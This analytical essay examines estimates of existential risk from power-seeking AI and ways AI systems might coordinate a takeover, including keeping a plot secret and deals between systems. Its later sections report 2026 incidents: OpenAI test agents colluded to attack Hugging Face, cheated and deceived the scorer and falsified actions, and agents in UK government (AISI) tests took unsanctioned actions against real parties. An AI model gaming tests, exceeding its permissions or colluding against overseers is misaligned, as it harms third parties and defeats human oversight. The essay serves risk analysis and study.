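Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to over 77% (Nate Soares). Ten of them gave probabilities for all of the first four premises. Multiplying each reviewer's four probabilities gives results from 0.0045% to 47%, with a median of about 7%.

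The reviewers doubted different premises. Thorstad gave just 0.1% for the third premise, because he wanted a better argument that power-seeking would arise at all, and 0.5% for the fifth. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises. His overall figure was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's, because he expected APS systems to arrive later and thought that people could probably correct misaligned ones. David Wallace, another philosopher, gave only 10% for the first premise, but 95% for the fourth and 75% for the fifth. His main doubt was whether anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but readers couldn't tell that from his overall figure of 2%.

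Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the six premises to a group of superforecasters. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith's account, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives the median answer for each premise. In the table, "so far" means the product of the probabilities for all the premises down to that row.

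| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
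| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. After four premises, the running products are close, at 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. After the last, they differ by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the fifth premise, which Carlsmith rated eight times as likely as they did. They therefore disagreed far less about whether AI systems would seek power on a large scale than about whether humans would lose power as a result.

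The agreement on the first four premises is partly luck, since the superforecasters' higher answers to the early premises offset their lower answer to the fourth. They also gave only a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. The two terms have different definitions, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wasn't sure the difference justified such a large gap. If their answer to the first premise were 40% instead of 80%, their first four answers would multiply to about 5%.

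The superforecasters' 40% for the last premise, that it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take permanent control, may have little to do with forecasting. The answer depends largely on what a person values, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to superforecasters on that.

He moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' overall view because their written reasons hadn't changed his mind much, their skill at long-range questions was unproven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that their lower answers had to make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more confident.

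The superforecasters also estimated the probability of catastrophe directly, at 1%, which is about five times the product of their answers to the premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's original reviewers, also gave an overall estimate higher than the product of his answers, but by a smaller factor. His six answers multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%.

### Does multiplying bias the result?

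A person can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this worry the "multiple stage fallacy," and Carlsmith discusses three ways it could happen.

When people estimate the probability of a premise, they may judge it by today's world instead of imagining that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose there is an even chance that society turns out to be careless about AI. If it does, the fourth and fifth premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each premise then has a 55% chance on average, and multiplying the two gives 30%. But if the fourth premise is true and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, society is probably careless. The probability of the fifth premise should therefore rise to 77%, which makes the correct product 42.5%.

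People also avoid giving probabilities close to 1, which matters more as the number of steps grows. Multiplying six steps at 98% each gives 89%. If a cautious person puts each step at 90%, the result falls to 53%, although no single estimate looks far wrong.

Finally, a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a system that doesn't look attractive. Carlsmith agrees, so he treats the product as a lower bound. But he says he'd be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that any one premise was false.

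To check for the other two biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, giving 65% for the technology, 35% for the difficulty of making it safe, and 20% for an existential catastrophe if both are true. The product is again about 5%. He also turned the premises round, so that each was a way for things to go well. There is a 35% chance that the systems won't be possible. If they are, there is a 65% chance that safety won't be much harder, and if it is, an 80% chance that no catastrophe follows. The chance of avoiding catastrophe by one of these routes is then:

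0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 0.95

The result had to agree, because he made his answers consistent across the versions. He conceded that the exercise was a weak test, since he was already used to thinking in six premises. A better test would give the short version to one group of people and the long version to another.

His other reply is that estimating the probability in one go has its own bias, because the forecaster can overlook how many things have to happen. A catastrophe may sound plausible as a story even though each part is uncertain. In a forum discussion of the report, one commenter said that good forecasters often break a question into steps for this reason. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events such as wars, and asking what would have to happen first usually lowers the estimate.

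The evidence is mixed on whether people's direct estimates match the product of their estimates for each step. The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times their product, but this isn't necessarily a bias, since a group's medians need not be consistent with one another. In a separate 2022 survey on similar steps, 42 people interested in AI risk gave overall estimates that roughly matched the products of their answers. However, people who see both questions in one questionnaire may adjust one answer to fit the other.

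### Does catastrophe need many failures, or safety many successes?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned, but thought its argument was structured backwards. He thought a good outcome needs many things to go right, so people should multiply the probabilities of the steps towards survival.

Whether the list contains steps to catastrophe or steps to survival can greatly change the estimate of someone who has no firm view about the steps. Suppose a person answers "probably, say 80%" to every unfamiliar question. If the list gives six things that must all happen for catastrophe, their answers imply a 26% chance of catastrophe. If it gives six things that must all happen for survival, the same answers imply a 26% chance of survival, and so a 74% chance of catastrophe. A consistent person would get the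 same result from either list, but few people are that consistent about events they have never seen.

Soares also multiplied to get his estimate, but he used fewer steps and much higher probabilities. He gave 85% for the technology, 95% for the difficulty of making it safe, and 95% for catastrophe if both held, which comes to 77%. Most of the gap between him and Carlsmith therefore comes from their beliefs about the world. Soares expected society to respond badly even to clear warnings, and he thought there was only a narrow range in which AI systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for humans to correct.

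Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the total at 30%, made a related point by comparing the problem to a strategy board game. Good players look for a position from which they'll probably win and work out how to get there, rather than only trying to avoid losing on the next turn. For AI, such a position might be one in which the main developers have agreed to slow down and trustworthy AI systems watch for dangerous ones. He thought Carlsmith's framing draws attention to one system, or one group of systems, and away from the number of people who could build another.

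Suppose that twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that seeks power on a large scale. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Someone thinking about a typical developer might enter 5% for this step without noticing that the premise is about all twenty. The 64% is too high if developers learn from one another's accidents, or if they use similar safety methods and so tend to succeed or fail together.

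Carlsmith agreed that humanity has to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humans, and that the report could have made this clearer. But he thought asking about good futures in general was too broad, because it would bring in the misuse of safe AI systems, disappointing futures without any disaster, and risks that have nothing to do with AI.

The better framing depends on how much damage a single failure can do. If one misaligned system could take over before anyone reacted, every developer would have to succeed every time, and Soares's list would fit better. If a system would first have to get past rival AI systems and people who had learned from earlier incidents, many things would have to go wrong, as in Carlsmith's list. The objection also applies more strongly to an attempt than to a takeover, because one reckless developer is enough for an attempt, however well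 everyone else is prepared to stop it.

### “Dissolving” the risk

In 2022 a health economist writing under a pseudonym replaced the single probability for each step with the whole range of people's answers, and concluded that we are more likely than not to live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. Its method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who claimed to “dissolve” the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations.

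The essay's figures come from the survey of 42 people mentioned above, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The survey's steps were close to Carlsmith's, but it had no 2070 deadline, did not ask whether anyone will build the technology, and asked separately about people deliberately using AI to cause extinction. For each step, a computer picked one person's answer at random. One run might use Anna's answer about incentives, Ben's about safety and Clara's about containment. Multiplying the chosen answers gave the risk in one possible world, and the computer repeated this 5,000 times.

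Multiplying the average answers in the usual way, without accounting for their spread, gave a risk of 18.7%. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The author summarized all the worlds with the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6%.

The typical world looks safe because a low probability affects the product much more than a high one. A step with a 1% probability divides the total by 100, and no other step can offset that, because even a step with a 100% probability leaves the total unchanged.

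A simplified version shows how far this can go. Suppose there are six steps, and for each step half of the people say 10% and half say 90%. A typical run then draws three low answers and three high ones:

0.1³ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0007

The typical world has a risk of 0.07%, but in one world in 64, all six answers are high and the risk is 53%. The arithmetic mean over all the possible worlds is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, more than twenty times the typical risk. Over half of that mean comes from the worlds where all six answers are high.

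### Which average matters

Critics replied that a person who doesn't know which world they live in should use the arithmetic mean, as with any set of competing views. That mean was 9.6% in the simulation, six times the headline figure.

In the discussion that followed, the author accepted a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean, but thought the distribution mattered more than any summary of it. The criticism doesn't undermine that point. If most of the danger lies in a minority of very risky worlds, it is worth finding out whether we live in one of them. The author thought the most useful question for finding this out was whether humans could stop a misaligned system that had already gained some resources. This was also the only step on which the self-described experts differed much from everyone else. They put the chance that humans would fail at about 75%, while the others put it at about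 50%.

The method works better for aliens than for AI because the two questions have different forms. The question about aliens is how likely it is that our galaxy has none. Suppose there is an even chance that the galaxy has ten billion civilisations besides ours and an even chance that it has none. The average is five billion, which is misleading because there is a 50% chance that we are alone. Adding uncertainty can therefore make an empty galaxy much more likely. For AI, the quantity that varies between worlds is itself a probability of catastrophe, and the overall probability is the average of those probabilities.

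The mathematics for two uncertain steps, x and y, is short. If E means the arithmetic mean, then:

E(xy) = E(x) × E(y) + cov(x, y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if x and y tend to be high together and zero if they vary independently. So when the steps are independent, widening the range of answers without moving their means lowers the typical risk but doesn't change the mean risk.

### Treating the steps as independent

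Another objection is that the simulation ignores covariance between a person's answers to different steps. Because it mixes different people's answers, it assumes that someone who gives a high answer to one step is no more likely than anyone else to give a high answer to the next.

One commenter imagined two forecasters. The first gives 10% for each of six steps, which multiplies to one in a million, and the second gives 99% for each, which multiplies to 94%. If we think each is equally likely to be right, the risk is about 47%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step instead gives an arithmetic mean of 2.6%. Nearly all of the resulting combinations include both optimistic and pessimistic answers, a mix that neither forecaster believes. The two probably disagree about something general, such as how well societies handle new dangers, so if the pessimist turned out to be wrong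 about the first step, we would have reason to trust their other answers less.

The author replied with a check on the survey. Leaving each person's answers together, instead of mixing them, gives these results:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Some people skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but they show roughly how much each choice matters. Mixing the answers lowers the arithmetic mean by almost half. Switching to the geometric mean lowers the result by a factor of six or more in both rows. The independence assumption therefore affects the headline figure, but the choice of average affects it much more. A reader who rejects both the independence assumption and the geometric mean gets 17.3%, close to the result of the ordinary calculation that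 the essay set out to correct.

Neither choice corrects for the poor sample. The respondents came from online forums where people discuss AI risk, so even the 17.3% mostly reflects what people interested in the subject thought in 2022.

### Mixing the steps with an outside view

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. Users set the six probabilities themselves or choose those of his reviewers, then add any amount of uncertainty to each. With Carlsmith's own figures, adding more uncertainty lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the arithmetic mean. The project's modellers concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion. They pointed out that if the steps lead to survival instead of catastrophe, the effect reverses and more uncertainty makes the typical world look more dangerous.

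The model's other addition is an outside view, a judgment that relies on comparable cases and on the general reliability of this sort of argument, not on the steps themselves. The modellers list five considerations:

- More intelligent species have displaced less intelligent ones, which raises the estimate.
- Earlier predictions of human extinction have been wrong. Many were really warnings about what would happen if nobody acted, and people did act.
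- It would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the most important century in history, though unusually fast economic growth gives some reason to think that we do.
- Forecasts of the distant future have a poor record when the forecasters couldn't test their ideas along the way.
- People often overestimate how much a new technology will change society.

The model doesn't calculate a probability from these considerations. Users read them, enter their own outside-view figure, and decide how much weight to give it. Treated as a weighted average, in which Carlsmith's steps count w times as much as the outside view, the result is:

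(w × inside view + outside view) ÷ (w + 1)

If the inside view is Carlsmith's 5%, this gives the following results for outside views of 1% and 50%. Someone impressed by the record of failed predictions might choose 1%, and someone who compares humans to the megafauna might choose 50%.

| Weight on steps : weight on outside view | Outside view of 1% | Outside view of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 4% | 16% |
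| 1 : 1 | 3% | 28% |
| 1 : 3 | 2% | 39% |

The weight hardly matters with the low outside view, but with the high one the result more than doubles between the top row and the bottom. Two people could therefore agree on all six premises and still get 2% and 39%, because the outside view and its weight are chosen separately from the premises. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the default setting did. Their reasons, such as that financial markets didn't seem to expect transformative AI soon, support giving the outside view more weight, but not equal weight in particular.

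Mixing can also count the same doubts twice. Carlsmith says he tried to allow for two outside-view doubts in his six probabilities: that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it. Combining his 5% with a low outside view lowers it again for some of the same reasons. To avoid this, users would need to estimate the six probabilities as if they fully trusted this kind of argument, then apply their general doubts once at the end.

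Some explicit models don't multiply steps. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes a simulation in which AI labour that cooperates with humans competes against AI labour that evades them. In its central run, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative. This figure is a share of the work, not a probability of takeover.

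## How likely are AI systems to act together?

Carlsmith's argument has no factor for cooperation between AI systems. Estimating the probability of a coordinated takeover attempt requires adding P(C | A), the probability that several systems act together if at least one tries to take control.

Suppose that five AI systems are in use and that each has a 10% chance of being willing to join an attempt. If they decide independently, the chance that all five are willing is:

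0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%

Suppose each of five AI systems has a 10% chance of joining a takeover attempt. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.001%. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 10%, which is 10,000 times higher.

Real systems probably fall in between. In the table below, a correlation of 0 means the five systems decide independently, and 1 means they always decide alike. In the middle rows, the systems share an uncertain probability of joining, modeled as a Beta distribution with a mean of 10%.

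| Correlation | At least one willing | At least two willing | All five willing | At least two willing, if any is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 8% | 0.001% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 11% | 0.06% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 13% | 2.4% | 62% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes it about sixty times more likely that all five systems are willing than if they were independent. But the chance that at least two are willing stays between 8% and 13%, whatever the correlation. Correlation therefore matters much more if an attempt needs nearly every system than if two are enough.

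Correlation also lowers the chance that any system is willing to join a takeover attempt, because five different systems give five separate chances for one to be willing, while identical copies give only one. But if the copies are willing, there is no well-behaved copy to warn anyone.

The last column comes closest to P(C | A), but it is too high for systems that can't communicate, since two willing systems that never find each other don't make a coordinated attempt. It may be too low for systems that can persuade one another. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of starting an attempt, and each of the other four has a 60% chance of joining once the ones before it have. The chance that all five act together is then:

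0.1 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 1.3%

That is about 1,300 times the figure for independent systems.

### Copies and rivals

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If training has given one copy a tendency to seek power, all of them have it. The copies still won't always act alike, because they have different tasks, have read different things since they started, and produce output that is partly random.

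How much this variation matters depends on what the 10% means. It might be the chance that training has produced a model that would join whenever it could. In that case, nearly all the copies will join or nearly all will refuse, and the chance that all five join is close to 10%. Alternatively, the model might join one time in ten, depending on its task and on luck. The copies' choices are then closer to independent, and the chance that all five join is much lower. Most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is about what goals training will produce, so for five copies of one model, the chance should be near 10%.

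Rival developers use different data, training methods and safety measures, so a flaw in one company's model may not appear in another's. But their models' decisions won't be fully independent, because developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. The models in Kauk's study, which came from many developers, gave similar answers about the risk from AI, although agreeing on a survey question is very different from agreeing to act. To act together, systems from rival developers would also have to find one another and decide how to divide any gains.

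*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the ways groups of AI systems can cause harm into three types. Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite shared goals, conflict arises from differing goals, and collusion is cooperation that people don't want. A coordinated takeover attempt would be collusion. Miscoordination or conflict could prevent one, so evidence that AI systems often fail to cooperate should lower P(C | A), even though conflict between them may be dangerous for other reasons.

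### Does one agent ever hold most of the power?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued that a unified AI takeover is unlikely in an outline he posted on a forum for criticism. In the scenario he disputes, an AI system, or a group acting as one, hides its real goals while it is weak, strikes when it is strong enough, and then reshapes the world to suit itself. In his alternative, there are still misaligned systems, but they trade, compromise and work within the law, as people with conflicting goals mostly do now.

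He begins with a base rate. Wealth among individuals, revenue among businesses and power among nations are all distributed very unequally, but one person, business or nation rarely has more than about 80% of the total. If power among AI systems follows the same pattern, each system will have serious rivals, and the prior probability that one agent could easily take over the world should be low.

Barnett answers several versions of the objection that AI systems could combine against humans. He agrees that they will become good at coordinating, but expects this ability to grow gradually, so that people can see power becoming concentrated and respond. He doubts that copies would automatically unite, because each might want things for itself. Further training for different uses would also make closely related systems differ. He takes a shared grievance against humans more seriously, and suggests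 giving AI systems legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt.

His other argument is that an attempt may not be worth making. War is wasteful and risky, and if humans are too weak to threaten a powerful AI system, it gains little by defeating them. Suppose a system could get a share k of the world's resources by trade, or all of them with probability s by attempting a takeover, and would end up with nothing if the attempt failed. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should attempt a takeover only when:

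s > k

An AI system that could get 10% of all resources through trade would need more than a 10% chance of success to prefer a takeover attempt. It would need a higher chance if each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the one before. For example, if value grows with the square root of the amount, a 10% share is worth 32% as much as everything, so the system would need more than a 32% chance.

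Commenters disputed both arguments. One suggested that Barnett should also consider power among biological species. Humans dominate other species although no single human holds most of the power, so a group can displace another without being a single agent. The same commenter thought that the losses from a war might be trivial to a system that could go on to use resources far beyond Earth, and that humans would remain a threat as long as they could build new AI systems with different goals. Slow change doesn't guarantee that people will respond either, since they have known about climate change for decades and have still found it hard to act.

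Another commenter thought a shift in power might be sudden. If people can use powerful AI to make rapid progress on alignment, misaligned systems that gain an advantage over humans may expect to lose it soon, which gives them a reason to act quickly. Barnett replied that the commenter had assumed the point in dispute, that misaligned systems would form an alliance. He expected people, AI systems and groups of both to compete with one another, with no clear division into two sides.

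Barnett's base rate is a better argument against a lone takeover than against a coordinated attempt. Coup plotters rarely hold 80% of a country's power when they act, and about half of attempted coups succeed. Barnett himself accepts revolutions as a reasonable reference class. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, which he called low, though most of the superforecasters gave a far lower probability for extinction.

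In a separate online argument, one participant doubted that powerful AI systems would form a coalition at all, because people build each system to serve a particular owner and the systems have no natural reason to side with one another. The other side replied that humans are far from the best possible coordinators, and that AI systems might use methods people lack, such as inspecting each other's code before making a deal. Even without such methods, groups of humans have organised coups. But this only shows that AI systems might coordinate well, and they could use the same abilities to cooperate with humans against a plot.

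### Who can make the better offer?

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in one version of which AI systems take control of the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a response that it underrates humanity's ability to defend itself. Two commenters on his response discussed what a coalition would need, debating whether humans or other misaligned systems would be better placed to offer a misaligned system a deal.

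One commenter expected AI systems to do better. Even if humans could prevent a takeover by credibly offering AI systems a large share of future resources, the commenter thought it less than 50% likely that humans would do so. The other replied that a few people could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity, and that a modest offer might be enough for a system that gains little from ever more resources. The first commenter accepted this for such systems, but thought a few individuals would struggle to give AI systems legal rights that nobody would later reverse.

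The plotters would also have trouble trusting each other. A system that is planning to break the law and lie to humans can't expect other systems to take its promises at face value. The first commenter answered that the plotters would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. The commenter added that evidence that this is very difficult would make a coordinated takeover seem meaningfully less likely. This is one of the few cruxes anyone has named for this step. Keeping bargaining power matters most for rivals, because copies that all want the same outcome have nothing to divide unless each wants power for itself.

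The plotters also have to keep the plan from humans. If each system they approach has an independent 5% chance of reporting them, a plan that involves five systems has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of staying secret, and one that involves fifty has only an 8% chance. If the systems are copies of each other, these chances aren't independent, because whatever stops one copy from reporting will probably stop the others. The two commenters disagreed about how useful a report would be. One thought humans might be unable to judge a complicated accusation by one AI system against another. The other thought there could be evidence anyone would understand, such as an attempt by the accused system to copy itself elsewhere.

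### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents acted together without permission. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

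*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

The agents divided up the work. In the first three hours of activity on the main message board, 53 of them posted 1,188 messages. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Agents also agreed on ways to pause or veto one another's actions, and some later signed their messages to prove who sent them. The system didn't always work. In one case an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing, and went ahead.

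Most of this effort went into cheating on the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires, and agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. According to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the investigation for Redwood, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to get round this check. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the cheat alone would have earned them a pass.

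Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but the results match the rest of what they read.

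Very few agents objected. The investigators found one that declined to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another that vetoed a plan to email a real person. Between three and six agents considered reporting the others to humans, but none did. Some saw no easy way to do so, and others thought it wasn't their task.

### Seven hundred agents, or one?

The base rate these counts imply depends on which agents go in the denominator. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was under way joined the attack. The 700 agents were about 58% of all those that had used the board, and at most about 3.5% of those that OpenAI launched.

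About 95% of the 700 agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so none of these percentages is the chance that an independently chosen AI system would join an attack. Under the formula used for correlated forecasters, even a correlation of 0.1 between the agents' decisions would make the 700 agents equivalent to only about ten independent observations.

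The agents also influenced one another. An agent that came to the board late found hundreds of others already at work and instructions for joining them. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If the first few agents had failed to find a way to communicate, most of the others might never have joined in.

The two models seem to have behaved differently. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because they mentioned the main message board, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, about three in ten of the Sol agents with access to the board took part, compared with about six in ten for the research model. The comparison is rough because some agents may have stopped running before the attack began, but it fits the expectation that copies of one model are more alike than different models are.

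Training may explain some of the cooperation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Agents had been using an unintended message board since May, including during some of this training. The earlier messages show that what happened in July had some precedent, but they add little independent evidence because they may have helped cause it.

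Even if the whole incident counts as one event, the number of trials is unknown. With a uniform prior, one event in ten comparable tests would put the chance of another in the next test at 17%, and one in a thousand would put it at 0.2%. Nobody has published a count of comparable tests in which the agents had a chance to cooperate and didn't.

### The UK runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month and did publish the number of trials. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

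Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These runs show that copies of a model don't always act alike, since about four in five of the Mythos 5 runs had no such action. But the nine runs that did weren't independent. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity, and a handful of related actions occurred elsewhere. An agent, possibly the same one, left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

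The 8% is a rate of unsanctioned actions, only some of which involved cooperation. AISI didn't report a separate rate for cooperation, and none of the 19 actions was an attempt to take decisive control.

### From tests to ordinary use

The conditions in both sets of tests made misbehavior more likely. The tasks called for hacking, so an agent that looked for ways past obstacles was doing part of what the testers had asked. Many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible. AISI's instructions were wrong in some runs and led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The testers had also switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

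In ordinary use, companies have those filters on and most tasks have nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe, and it never intended to release the research model. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts. It was also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

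In some respects, deployment is riskier than testing. Far more agents are in use than in any test, some have access to valuable systems, and they have many more chances to encounter one another. A rate of one in a million per task would almost certainly not show up in 122 runs, but it would produce about a thousand cases in a billion tasks. So the test rates don't set an upper limit on the number of incidents in deployment, or a lower limit on the rate per task.

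### Passing a test and taking control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cooperating to pass a test. Some were even willing to ruin their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked, often because they thought they could no longer pass themselves. A takeover attempt would need some of the same skills, including dividing up work and sharing discoveries, but would have a different aim. An agent that aims only to pass a test has no further use for power once it has passed.

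METR and Redwood's investigators found that the agents put a great deal of effort into deceiving the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had falsified, all in small tests. The agents also reasoned frequently about getting past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about avoiding detection by people. This is evidence against treating the incident as a small takeover attempt, because a group that wanted lasting control would have to worry about the people who could switch it off.

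The investigation isn't conclusive, because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

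The two aims can also lead to similar behaviour. The investigators classified the reasons of 100 agents and found that two-thirds were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. Instrumental convergence predicts this even for an agent that cares only about its score. One investigator later gave the personal view that the agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of the scorer. If so, their stealth was limited more by their aim than by their ability.

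For a forecaster, it helps to split the coordination factor in two:

P(C | A) = P(able to coordinate | A) × P(choose to coordinate | able, A)

The incident is good evidence that copies of one model can coordinate on a large scale, at least for a few days when nobody stops them. It is much weaker evidence about whether systems that wanted control would choose to seek it together. Both models in the attack came from OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show whether systems from rival developers would trust one another enough to try.

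## How far should new evidence move the estimate?

By Bayes' rule, how much the Hugging Face attack should change someone's June 2026 estimate of AI takeover risk depends on that prior estimate and on the likelihood ratio.

Let H be the hypothesis that AI systems of the coming generation would join a coordinated takeover attempt if they saw a good chance of success. The evidence is one large case of AI agents coordinating without permission. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose the chance of seeing such a case by now was 60% if H is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3. For someone who started at 5%, the odds on H rise from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of about 14%.

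H describes only a willingness to act, so the probability of an attempt also depends on whether willing systems ever see a good opportunity. Someone who gives H a probability of 14%, and thinks willing systems have a 50% chance of ever seeing one, gets about 7% for an attempt of this kind.

Here is the same calculation for three starting points and three likelihood ratios:

| Prior for H | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
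|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14% | 34% |
| 30% | 18% | 56% | 81% |

With a ratio of 3, people who start at 0.5%, 5% and 30% end up at 1.5%, 14% and 56%, even though they agree completely about what the attack shows. The first still considers H very unlikely, while the third now thinks it is more likely than not. The person who started at 0.5% would need a ratio of about 85 to reach 30%, which would take roughly four independent pieces of evidence as strong as this one. The ratio also matters, since the person who started at 5% could end up anywhere from 2.6% to 34%, depending on which of these ratios they accept.

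### Arguing about the ratio

Defending a likelihood ratio requires saying what AI systems would probably have done under each hypothesis. The main alternative to H is that the agents only wanted to pass their test. This explanation predicts much of what happened, because OpenAI had trained most of the agents for persistence and collaboration, and many had impossible tasks.

Suppose that if H is false, there is a 30% chance that the systems will break rules for a better score and a 70% chance that they are mostly obedient. Suppose also that a large case of unsanctioned coordination is 60% likely with score-chasing systems, just as it is under H, but only 3% likely with obedient ones. That gives the 20% used above. For the person who started at 5%, the attack changes the probabilities like this:

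| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Would join a takeover attempt (H) | 5% | 14% |
| Chase scores but would not join | 28.5% | 77% |
| Mostly obedient | 66.5% | 9% |

H becomes more probable only because the attack is such strong evidence that the systems are not obedient. The attack does not help distinguish H from score-chasing, which is now by far the most probable explanation.

Telling those two apart requires evidence about motives. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also showed little interest in altering the record of their own reasoning, where a plot against humans would be easiest to find. Suppose the chance of seeing evidence like this is 30% if H is true and 90% if H is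 false. The likelihood ratio is then one third, which cancels the earlier ratio of 3 and returns the estimate to 5%.

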